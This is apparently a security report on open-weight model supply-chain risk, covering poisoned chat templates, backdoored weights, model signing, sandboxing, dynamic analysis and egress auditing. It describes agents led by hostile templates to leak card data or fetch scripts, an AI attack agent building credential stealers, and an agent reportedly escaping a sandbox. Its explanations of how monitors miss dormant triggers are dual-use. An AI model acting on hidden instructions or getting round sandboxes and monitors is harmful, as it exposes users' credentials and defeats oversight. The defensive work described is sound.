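### What the hubs check

Siddiq and colleagues compared the five hubs' protections as of October 2025:

| Hub | Who decides what is published | Documented automatic scanning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | any user can upload | malware, pickles and leaked passwords or keys, plus two outside companies' scanners |
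| OpenCSG | any user can upload, with optional moderation | none |
| ModelScope | any user can upload | none |
| OpenMMLab | maintainers review every contribution | none |
| PyTorch Hub | any user can upload | none |

No hub fully sandboxed custom code. The researchers relied on documentation and observable behaviour, so they may have missed safeguards that a hub did not describe. OpenMMLab's human review may protect users better than automatic scanning, but OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories to review. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms their identity but does not mean that anyone has audited their models.

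Hugging Face has since added VirusTotal, and Cisco has extended its ClamAV scanner to cover threats specific to AI models. Both changes add to the checks for malicious code. In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation had scanning pages for malware, pickles, secrets and the two outside scanners, but none for chat templates.

### Poisoned templates on Hugging Face

Fogel and colleagues tested whether those scanners would flag a hostile template. They uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face and removed them after the scans finished. They report that no scan flagged any of the models. Their published evidence is a screenshot of a completed scan with no warning for one model, a tampered Phi-4.

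The result is believable even with only one screenshot, because the scanners were designed to detect malware, dangerous pickles and flaws in model files, and the template contained only ordinary text and conditions. The researchers do not mention VirusTotal, so the test may predate its arrival, but an antivirus engine would be unlikely to flag English text.

Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio took responsibility for the problem when the researchers disclosed it in June 2025. Hugging Face said it would consider the issue in future versions of its site, but neither company had committed to a fix when the study came out in 2026. Hugging Face disabled the hostile GGUF repositories in November 2026, but only after an outsider's scan found them.

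### Comparing a template with the original

Users can check chat templates themselves without waiting for the hubs. Fogel and colleagues published a small tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes at all. If the hashes differ, the tool displays every added or removed line. The backdoors Fogel and colleagues wrote added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so the comparison reveals changes that a person reading a whole template could easily miss.

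Comparing a model's chat template with the original also flags harmless edits, which companies and volunteers often have good reasons to make. Sometimes there is no original to compare with, as when Kimi K3 came out. Fogel and colleagues conclude that so many false alarms make the method impractical at scale.

That seems too pessimistic. The researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, or about one for every 58 repositories. A hub could have people review each template once, record its hash, and give new ones closer attention. How practical this is depends on how many new templates appear each day, which the researchers do not report.

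The task is much smaller for one user with one model. The user has to compare the template in the downloaded file, since the one shown on the repository's page may come from a different file. If the differences are hard to judge, the user can often replace the template instead. For example, llama.cpp accepts a template from a separate file, so the user can supply the publisher's version.

### What safetensors guarantees

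Safetensors removes the main danger of pickle because the file can't name functions for the loader to call. Opening the weights doesn't run code from the file unless the loading software itself has a flaw.

The safetensors guarantee covers only the weight file. A repository with safetensors weights can still include malicious Python code, a tampered tokenizer or a chat template with hidden instructions, and the weights themselves can contain a trained trigger.

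### Pinning a version and checking a hash

Pinning a version keeps out later changes but not malware already in that version. Someone who had pinned the first version of the Mir2k models would have kept the clean template when the attacker replaced it four days later, but would also have kept the trojan already at the end of the file. A pin also covers only the repository itself, so any files that its code downloads from elsewhere can still change.

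A user can check a file's hash to confirm that it is identical to the file someone else described. The source of the expected hash matters, because an attacker who controls a model's page can publish a correct hash for a malicious file. Hashes can also identify known malicious files under new names, which is how a German security writer recognised the timdedid model on Ollama.

### How model signing works

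A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Signing a model requires a slightly unusual method because a model consists of many files, some of them enormous. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the standard format that June. The publisher signs a list of all the files and their hashes, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. An attacker then can't replace a signed tokenizer without invalidating the signature.

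CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes the check in this order:

1. Decide whether to trust the identity that signed the list.
2. Verify the signature on the list.
3. Recalculate the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the list.

CoSAI recommends checking model files right after download and again just before loading, since they can change in between. It also warns that attackers can use leaked long-lived signing keys to sign malicious files. The OpenSSF tool therefore also supports Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates.

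NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also says Google's Kaggle has integrated signing, but the details describe a prototype and an experiment. Hugging Face lets users sign individual changes to a repository, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* suggests relying on signed changes when loading pickles. Signing has made little difference so far to GGUF files, which are what most people run at home. Fogel and colleagues note that people redistribute these files without signatures or any record of how they were made.

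### A valid signature on a harmful model

If the Mir2k attacker had signed both "uncensored" models, a user's software would have recalculated the hashes, found that they matched the list, and correctly reported a valid signature from Mir2k, even though the trojan was still in the file.

A signature helps only if the user has a reason to trust the name on it. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. A signature check could have shown that OpenAI had not signed the copy, but only to users who knew to expect OpenAI's signature. Many would probably have accepted any "signed" message.

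In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs each upload automatically using the uploader's login, which makes signing easy for honest publishers. But someone who had stolen the login would presumably also get a valid signature in the publisher's name. Sigstore's public log would record the signing, which could help investigators afterwards.

CoSAI states that with signing, the risk of a distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated". That is true only if the publisher signs the files and the user checks the signature. CoSAI acknowledges elsewhere that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can attach further signed claims, such as a test score, but the signature establishes only who made the claim, not whether it is true.

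### When the signed file is not the one people run

A trustworthy publisher's signature often doesn't cover the file that users run. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that developers sign the full-precision weights, while many users run a version that someone else quantized. That person can sign the quantized file too, but the signature would be valid even if they were dishonest.

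A stronger check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai write the converted file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where W is the full-precision weights, θ the settings for compressing each part, C the calibration data, M the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and E the software and hardware that did the conversion. T is the conversion itself. To reproduce Q exactly, a checker needs all of these.

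An examination of 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 found none that recorded everything needed to reproduce its files. This result was nearly certain in advance because GGUF has no standard field for E. The files may still be reproducible, since the weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories. They reproduced one using only the information the converter had published. Once they also knew the exact compression settings for each block of weights and a compiler option that affects rounding, they had reproduced seven in total. A mismatch between a rebuilt file and the published one can therefore have an innocent cause, so it is currently very weak evidence of tampering. It would be good evidence if converters recorded these details.

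Rebuilding can catch a converter who changed the weights, but not a publisher whose full-precision weights were already malicious. It can also miss a hostile template. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights and took the template and tokenizer from the published GGUF file. The poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded had unchanged weights and could have passed this test, so a user would still need to compare the templates.

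## What does a sandbox stop?

A sandbox limits which files, credentials, devices and networks a program can reach. It restricts a payload even if nobody knows the payload is there, so it is useful when the checks before loading have found nothing but the user still doesn't trust the model. It works well against code, but it doesn't stop false answers or harmful suggestions, because the model's text has to leave the sandbox for anyone to use it. It also can't protect anything that an agent has permission to use.

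### Layers of isolation

Most sandboxes control a program's access to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can do calculations on its own, but to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it has to send the kernel a request called a system call.

| Layer | What it protects | What a payload can still reach or attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted template rendering | the machine, from code in a chat template | everything, if the payload is anywhere other than the template |
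| Unprivileged process | system files and other users' private files | files open to all users, the network, the kernel |
| Container | files and programs outside the container | the host machine's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | most of the host's kernel | gVisor itself and the few kernel functions it uses |
| Lightweight virtual machine | the host's kernel | the virtualisation software and any devices the user connects |

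Restricted template rendering is the narrowest layer. It would have stopped templates from running code in llama-cpp-python and SGLang, but it doesn't affect a malicious pickle in the same bundle or the text a template produces.

An unprivileged process runs under a user account with few permissions. If that account owns nothing valuable, a code payload has much less to steal. The payload can still use the network unless something else blocks it, and it can try to gain more permissions by exploiting kernel flaws.

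A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of what is running. A credential stealer inside it finds no browser passwords because the browser's files aren't there. But containers share the host's kernel, so a payload that exploits a kernel flaw may escape. It may also escape from a carelessly configured container, such as one with administrator rights on the host. The attacker behind the counterfeit Qwen2 models published a version that could break out of a container.

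gVisor, a program developed by Google, adds a kernel layer between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller range of requests to the host's kernel. A payload would usually have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the host.

A lightweight virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep it separate from the host. A payload that took over this kernel would still need another flaw, in the virtualisation software or the hardware, to get out of the virtual machine. The machine is "lightweight" because it leaves out most of an ordinary virtual machine's simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack.

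### Graphics cards and speed

Large models usually need a graphics card, which makes isolation harder. Part of the card's driver, the software that operates it, runs in the kernel. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from eight national agencies, warns that the card's drivers and firmware give attackers more targets.

A container normally uses the host's graphics driver, so a payload inside can send requests to it. gVisor can also pass graphics requests to the host's driver, which weakens its protection there. A virtual machine can have a whole graphics card to itself and run the driver inside, which keeps driver flaws away from the host's kernel. But other programs can't use the card at the same time, and not every lightweight virtual machine supports this. Small models can avoid the problem by running on the main processor.

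Isolation can also slow a model down. gVisor adds work to each system call, so the slowdown depends on how many calls the model makes. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, measured a similar slowdown when they intercepted every system call of models running on a laptop's main processor. Interception added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds, on top of a fixed setup time of up to about 2.3 seconds. During loading, the delay grew roughly with the model's size, because larger files take more system calls to read. Size made little difference while the model produced output, since matrix multiplication needs no system calls.

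gVisor would probably follow the same pattern and slow down loading more than answering. That is an inference from a different tool, and it may not hold for graphics cards, because each batch of work for the card can involve requests to the driver.

### A contained model server

Suppose a company wants its staff to try an unfamiliar model. It runs the inference engine in a lightweight virtual machine with these restrictions:

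- The engine can read the model's files but can't change them.
- The virtual machine holds no passwords, access keys or other credentials.
- It has no home directory, the folder where a user's documents and settings are normally kept.
- It has no network connection.

A separate program outside the virtual machine takes each question from the staff, passes it to the engine through a local channel and returns the reply. The company has to install all the software in advance because the engine can't download anything. Some harmless models would fail in this setup because their code downloads more files when it runs.

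The table shows what would happen to each kind of payload. "Contained" means the payload takes effect, but only inside the virtual machine.

| Payload | Blocked | Contained | Untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code in a pickle or a Python file | reverse shells, further downloads, theft of credentials and documents, changes to the model's files | crashes, wasted computing power, reading of questions in memory | altered replies |
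| Hidden instructions in a template | – | – | false answers, links, harmful commands |
| Behaviour trained into the weights | – | – | false answers, insecure code, harmful commands |

The server gives strong protection against malicious code. A reverse shell can't connect to its operator, and a miner can't send its results to anyone, though it can still waste electricity. But code in the engine's process can read the questions staff ask and change the answers they receive. If many people share the server, the code could also put one person's question into another person's reply. Restarting the virtual machine removes the payload from memory, but it will run again when the engine next loads the model.

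Hidden instructions and trained behaviour work without any of the things the company has removed. The engine applies the template as usual, the model produces its reply, and the reply leaves the sandbox through the normal output channel. If the reply contains a link to an attacker's site, an employee can open it in a browser with a network connection. If it contains insecure code, an employee may copy the code into a product.

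Keeping the model on a separate machine helps against one of the GGUF attacks of November 2026. The Mir2k models' trojan is in the model file on the server, so an employee who ran the models' command on their own computer would probably only get an error. The separation would not protect against a command that downloaded its malware from the internet, because that command would not need the model file.

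### What an agent is allowed to use

A model that works as an agent often needs some of what the company removed. A coding agent needs the project's files, and a shopping agent needs a way to pay. In the Browser Use experiment, a container would not have protected the buyer's card unless network rules had also blocked the researchers' server.

The sandbox has to enclose the agent's tools as well as the model. If a malicious model ran in the sealed server but the agent's shell ran on a developer's laptop, the script the model told the agent to download would run on the laptop. If the shell ran in a disposable virtual machine instead, the script could reach only that machine and whatever the developer had put in it.

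Even then, the agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox. The hostile script in the OpenHands experiment, for example, was part of the web application the developer had asked for. A person or another program has to review such work before anyone uses it.

Governments have started to address agents separately. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with other US, Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. The announcement lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains permissions it shouldn't have, among the risks of agents. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, one recommendation is to start with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually. That is sensible for an untrusted model, because a sandbox can't detect whether an agent is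 using its permissions for the user or for an attacker.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's systems have to open files uploaded by strangers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a malicious dataset used two features of the company's processing system to run code. One feature loaded datasets using code supplied by the uploader, and the other filled in templates in a dataset's configuration. Neither involved a model, but they resemble remote code and chat templates, two features that make models dangerous.

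The code first ran on a worker, a machine that processes uploads. The intruder gained control of the underlying server, then collected credentials that opened several internal clusters, or groups of servers. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

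The first step was serious, but the later ones made the intrusion much larger. If the worker had been as isolated as the model server described above, the malicious dataset could still have run code, but the intruder would have found no credentials and no route to the clusters. A real worker needs slightly more access because it has to receive uploads and send back results, but it can do both with a separate credential that grants no other access.

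Hugging Face closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and set stricter rules for what its clusters may run. The news site Forkast adds that the company gave an internal service separate credentials for each cluster. It also stopped workloads from contacting the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud server can get information and, often, credentials.

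The flaw was in local processing, so network controls would not have stopped the hostile code from first running. But blocking the metadata service, which is a network control, makes the next step harder for an intruder who already has code running. Forkast's conclusion that network controls won't help against such flaws is therefore too strong for the intrusion as a whole.

In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) compares processing outside data to operating a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code. Companies expect a CI runner to execute code, so they have reason to restrict it from the start. The same precaution makes sense for a machine that scans models, converts them to GGUF or makes previews of datasets, even if its owner thinks of it as only reading files, because some of those files can run code.

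### What official guidance recommends

NCSC-NZ published the eight-agency guidance on 6 March 2026, four months before the intrusion. It advises organisations to put outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, test it there, and move it to internal systems only after it has passed basic security checks. For models, it recommends file formats that can't run code and safe loading settings such as weights-only. Software should have only the permissions it needs for its task. NCSC-NZ also warns that hidden triggers can be hard to detect before testing.

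*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, gives more specific advice on isolation. It recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, monitoring the network, and configuring firewalls to allow only approved connections. The 2026 guidance still refers readers to it. Either a container or a virtual machine may be enough for an ordinary model from a trusted publisher. If a model is suspected of carrying a code payload, the virtual machine's separate kernel is a good reason to prefer it.

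The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been slower. It is adapting its general security controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. (The name used "AI" until October 2026, when NIST changed the term to comply with an executive order.) By 20 October, the project's page had a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of five planned uses. The outline covers predictive AI, not language models or agents. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), another NIST document, came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025. None of these documents gives detailed instructions for isolating an untrusted language model.

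### Watching a suspect model run

A sandbox also gives a defender a safe place to run a suspect model and record what it does. A malicious file can disguise its code, but it usually has to make system calls to do any damage. Harmful calls are hard to tell from ordinary ones, because loading a single benign model can produce thousands of calls.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a tool that loads a model, gives it a made-up input such as a random image or a sequence of tokens, and links each system call to the operation that caused it. It then looks for sequences that match any of 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. For example, reading a credential file doesn't raise an alarm by itself, but reading it and then sending data to an outside address does.

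Digregorio and colleagues, who had earlier found the flaws in supposedly secure loading methods, took the opposite approach with their tool, RE-MOAT. They listed what each framework normally does while it loads or runs a model, and the tool flags everything else. The lists have only 4 to 21 entries because models for the same framework use the computer in much the same way. The researchers built the lists from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two days.

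Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious models from the PickleBall study. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelShield | observes loading and use | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| DynaHug | observes loading | 84 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| PickleScan | reads the file | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
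| ModelScan | reads the file | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleBall | restricts loading | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious models, or 44%. Most of these misses are of little concern. In 23, the code ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four others were broken, and one had been labelled malicious by mistake. The remaining nine are more worrying. Five needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once the researchers installed that software. Four were written for Windows, but the test machine ran Linux.

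Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on almost the same models and report no missed attacks and no false alarms. But they first excluded three Windows payloads and reclassified 22 other "malicious" models as harmless, mostly because those models only printed something. With labels closer to the original ones, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models and still raised no false alarms. The relabelling is reasonable if the question is whether a model harms the computer, but the perfect score depends partly on what the researchers counted as an attack.

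Both tools also did well against disguised or unfamiliar attacks. ModelShield caught all 29 published variants in its test, which no file scanner did. RE-MOAT caught 31 test attacks, most based on known flaws in Keras and PyTorch, without rules written for those flaws.

### Results on real hubs

A low false-alarm rate matters even more on a hub, where malicious models are rare. Digregorio and colleagues ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were malicious. They left out another 10,815 files, about 12% of those collected, because the models needed extra software.

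An earlier observation tool from Casey and colleagues looked for a fixed set of suspicious system calls and functions. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Yet in RE-MOAT's comparison, the same team's tool wrongly flagged only one harmless model, an error rate of 0.4%. Both results can be true if malicious models are rare. If one model in 2,500 is malicious, for example, an error rate of 0.4% produces about ten false alarms for every malicious model.

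ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and none on ModelScope or Kaggle. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell. The other was disguised as a small add-on for an image or language model, and it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. By 19 August, further scans had found 105 more malicious models, including two that the researchers call real malware. ModelShield caught one of these two within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads.

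These numbers don't show how many malicious models ModelShield missed. To get some idea, Ali and Case ran several file scanners on 10,000 of the same models. The scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before their payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more. Eight models are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the results support the researchers' advice to use both methods. File scanners can find code that doesn't run while a model is being observed, and observation can show which of the scanners' many warnings matter.

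Observation is slower than file scanning but fast enough for a model hub to use. ModelShield processed half the models within 12.3 seconds each, and 90% within 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,900 models a day, so 100 copies could cover Hugging Face's 3.3 million repositories in about a week if each repository held one model. That estimate is optimistic for language models, because the researchers limited each file to 5 GB and ModelShield does not support the GGUF format.

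### Why a clean run proves little about a dormant trigger

An observed run shows what a model did with one set of inputs, on one machine, at one time. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may not act if it depends on a particular input, a delay or its environment. The nine payloads that failed on their test machine are examples, although nobody designed them to hide. They would have looked harmless in the test but could have run on a victim's computer that had Windows or the right software.

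A sandbox test can also miss a payload if it only loads the model. Of the 41 malicious models ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when the tool used the model. RE-MOAT can observe both stages, but its large scan covered only loading, so it could have missed payloads that act later. Digregorio and colleagues add that RE-MOAT has no defence against a payload that detects it is being observed. They know of no model in circulation that does this, but attackers have had little reason to try it while few defenders observe models at all.

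Triggers in the template or the weights are even harder to catch. Even if a tester happens to use the trigger phrase and the model inserts a vulnerability into some code, the engine formats the prompt, multiplies matrices and returns text, as it does for any other request. It makes no suspicious system calls, so neither tool would detect the backdoor. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions.

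A tester could also read the model's replies, but random prompts will probably miss a rare trigger. The advice to move outside data to internal systems after testing therefore doesn't apply well to models. If a model is moved out of its sandbox after a clean run, a delayed code payload could later run without those restrictions. Keeping the sandbox in place while people use the model limits that payload whenever it runs.

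## What does outgoing network traffic reveal?

Malicious code that steals data or takes orders from an attacker usually has to contact another computer. Egress auditing, which restricts and records a system's outgoing connections, can therefore expose malicious code that no scanner recognised. How much a connection reveals depends on what the system normally does.

A model that answers questions from files on the same machine needs no outside connection, so even one attempt to connect from the contained model server described earlier would be worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, because inference software sometimes checks for updates or reports usage statistics, and publishers' own code often downloads extra files. The owner can find and disable these features, and after that the server should make no connection attempts.

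An agent that browses the web has no such clean baseline. It may contact hundreds of sites in a day, many of them for the first time, so its owner can learn very little from an unfamiliar address. A coding agent is in between, since it mostly needs a few sites for software packages and one for code.

A record of a connection doesn't show why it happened. For example, Cohere's sandbox blocked an upload, but the upload's destination didn't show whether anyone had planned it.

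### Deciding what to allow

Strict network controls block every connection except those to destinations on an allow-list, a policy called default deny. Docker's *Policies*, part of the software company's documentation for its agent sandboxes, describes two starting points. "Locked Down" permits no connections until the user adds destinations, while "Balanced" already permits AI companies' services, package managers and code hosts, among others. "Balanced" is more convenient, but code hosts accept uploads as well as downloads, and Docker warns that an agent could use a broad domain such as github.com to send data out.

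OpenAI gives users of its coding agent, Codex, a similar choice. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the internet is off by default while the agent works, but users can turn it on with a list of permitted domains and an optional ban on requests that send data. The scripts that set up the agent's environment can still go online to install software, so the default block would not apply to an untrusted model loaded in one of them.

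The rules need to run outside the sandbox, because a code payload may control everything inside it. Anthropic does this for its coding agent, Claude Code. The sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays requests. The proxy checks each destination and asks the user about new ones. But Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who see constant prompts stop reading them.

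The software that relays traffic can have flaws too. According to Techzine, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when an AI agent escaped its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which stores software packages and models for a company's other machines. A sealed server that needs no relay avoids this risk.

### What each record contains

Before a program can connect to a site by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address. A log of these lookups is easy to keep and shows which sites programs looked up. It misses connections to numeric addresses written into the program, because those need no lookup. A lookup also sends a message outside the server, so a sealed server should block lookups too.

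A proxy is harder to bypass if it is the only route to the network, but encryption hides most of what passes through it. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code proxy by default checks only the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Hostile code may therefore reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

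A decrypting proxy opens each request, checks it and encrypts it again. This lets it read the request's method, which distinguishes most downloads from most uploads. GET retrieves data from a server, while POST, PUT and PATCH normally send data to it. The owner has to configure the software in the sandbox to accept the proxy, and some programs will still reject it. The proxy also handles every password and document that passes through it, so it needs careful protection.

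| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name-lookup log | hosts that programs looked up | numeric addresses, and everything about the request |
| Proxy without decryption | host names, times and amounts of data | which page or repository, and the method |
| Proxy with decryption | host, method, path and content | traffic that does not go through the proxy |

The amount of outgoing data is a poor clue to whether credentials were stolen. An access key is usually under 200 characters long, and a server sends far more than that in routine messages while downloading a 16 GB model.

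### The models that stole credentials through the hub

The credential stealer that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026 shows why the method matters. ThreatRoundup summarises JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, in detail. A new Hugging Face account published the stealer as a tuned version of a small Llama model, and the attacker had given it three ways to start:

| Route | Default protection | Who would still be exposed |
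| --- | --- | --- |
| Python files named in the configuration | the trust flag is off | users who turn it on |
| two pickle files in place of weights | weights-only loading, in PyTorch 2.6 and later | users of older versions, or of software that turns it off |
| code in the chat template | Transformers renders templates in a restricted mode | servers that render templates without restrictions |

Someone with up-to-date software and default settings would have been safe from all three. The attacker presumably hoped to find a server that lacked at least one of the defaults.

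Once running, the payload collected the environment variables of its own process and of the first process in the container. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and on servers they often include passwords and access keys. The payload also looked for a token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers, and gathered details of the machine, its network routes and its graphics cards.

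The payload then saved all this as a new file in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using an access token the attacker had put in the code, so the attacker needed no other server. In a log that lists only host names, the theft would have looked like one more connection to Hugging Face from a machine that had just downloaded a model from there.

The attacker accidentally exposed the campaign when the payload ran on the machine that had created it, fourteen seconds after the upload. JFrog concludes with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, was testing its own work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its model. The test sent the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list to Hugging Face. The data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server and a pool of relays for disguising where traffic comes from. JFrog has not identified the person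 directing the agent.

About five hours later the account returned under a new name with a supposed Mistral model. This one had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The upload's code searched for a particular model folder and for the settings of several databases and messaging programs, which suggests the attacker was targeting one specific model-serving platform.

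Nine of the account's 13 repositories were uploads that tested how a tokenizer loader would handle malformed files. JFrog found no outside victim, and both places meant for stolen data were empty. The lack of files there is better evidence of whether data was stolen than a download count, because a successful theft should have left one.

### Why downloads only is a better rule

A rule allowing all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped this theft, but one allowing only downloads would have, even on a server that had run the payload.

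A ban on uploads works better for a hub than for the web as a whole. A program can put stolen data into the address of a page it requests, and an attacker who runs the server can read that address and get the data without an upload. But Hugging Face runs its own servers, so an attacker who only has an account there would not normally see what other people's machines requested.

ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models read from Hugging Face but not write to it. Its suggested rule blocks only the upload address for model repositories. Datasets on Hugging Face have a different upload address, so refusing all uploads would be safer. Either rule requires a decrypting proxy, or something else that can see each request's method and path, because downloads and uploads go to the same host.

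Another JFrog report, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026), shows that datasets are a real concern. It examined a malicious package that looked like an ordinary logging tool on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code. When a developer installed the package, a script downloaded a program for Windows, macOS or Linux from a public Hugging Face repository. The program recorded keystrokes and the clipboard, and started again whenever the computer restarted.

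The attacker could then order the program to compress any file or folder and upload the archive to a private Hugging Face dataset. The order included an account name and token, so the attacker could also use stolen accounts. The program resumed interrupted uploads when it reconnected, and checked the same public repository for new versions of itself. The attack didn't use a model, so a company could face this kind of theft even if it never ran an open-weight model.

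The datasets were private, so outsiders could not search them for victims the way JFrog did in November. Unlike the November models, the npm malware took its orders from a separate server with a fixed IP address. An allow-list that included Hugging Face but not that server would have let the malware in but blocked any new orders to upload data. The DNS lookup log would not have listed the server, because the malware already had its address.

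A ban on uploads would have blocked the theft but not the infection, because the malware itself arrived as a download.

### The shopping agent and the limits of method rules

In the Browser Use demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, the shopping agent sent the card details to the researchers' server in the URL of a GET request. A rule that permitted only GET requests would therefore not have blocked the leak. It would probably also have stopped the agent from placing orders, which requires sending data to the shop.

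An allow-list would have worked much better, because the agent's task required access to the shop but not to the researchers' server. The table compares three rules, assuming the allow-list contains the hub and any site the task needs, but none of the attacker's servers.

| Case | Listed sites, any method | Listed sites, downloads only | Any site, downloads only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake models, November 2026 | theft succeeds | blocked | blocked |
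| npm malware, April 2026 | orders blocked | orders and uploads blocked | uploads blocked |
| Shopping agent | blocked | theft blocked, but so is the purchase | theft succeeds |

The middle column is the safest and suits a server that only loads and runs models. If an agent has to submit forms, the owner can allow uploads to one shop and only downloads from the other sites on the list. An agent that may visit any site is much harder to protect, because either rule alone would have allowed this theft or stopped the agent from doing its job.

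The theft was visible in the browser's network log, which recorded a request to the researchers' server in the trials that reached the checkout and none in the three that did not. Someone who read the log afterwards could have found the address and cancelled the card, but they would have had to pick out one request among all those that a shopping site generates.

### Decoys and limited credentials

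A decoy credential is a fake password or access key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The owner leaves it where a thief would look and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. The November payload copied whole sets of environment variables, so it would have taken a decoy stored among them. The alarm works even if the stolen data passed through a permitted site unnoticed.

A decoy triggers an alert only after a theft, and only if the thief tries to use it, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

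Limiting what a real credential can do is more dependable. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that when the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the permitted branch, before attaching the real token. A payload could steal the limited credential but could do little with it elsewhere. The payload could still misuse the permitted branch while the agent was running.

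### How well monitoring works in practice

Monitoring of outgoing traffic is best documented for CI runners, which build and test code. Like model servers, they run other people's code and repeat much the same work each time. StepSecurity sells a monitor for them called Harden-Runner. According to StepSecurity's *Detections*, it learns which destinations each job normally contacts and, once that baseline is stable, raises an alert when the job contacts a new one.

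In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects used in their builds. According to OSV, StepSecurity detected the attack through an unauthorised outgoing connection. The connection went to a GitHub-owned site, which most reputation checks would trust, and stood out only because it had never appeared in the thousands of earlier runs StepSecurity had recorded.

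Monitoring caught this attack by flagging an unusual connection when other tools had detected nothing. The component used that connection to fetch its malicious code, which then printed the secrets in the build logs. For public projects, anyone could read those logs. A monitor that looked only for stolen data on the network would have missed the attack.

The same method would have worked less well against the November models. A server that regularly downloads from Hugging Face already has the site in its baseline, so the upload would not have counted as a new destination. A monitor can reduce this problem by recording the method and path of each request, which Harden-Runner also does. StepSecurity's earlier documentation describes an alert for uploads to a GitHub organisation other than the one running the job. A similar rule for Hugging Face would let a company publish its own models and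 still catch an upload to someone else's account.

A learned baseline can also miss a model that is malicious from its first run, because the monitor may learn to treat the attacker's server as normal. The owner of a model server should therefore write the list of permitted destinations by hand, which is easy when there are few or none.

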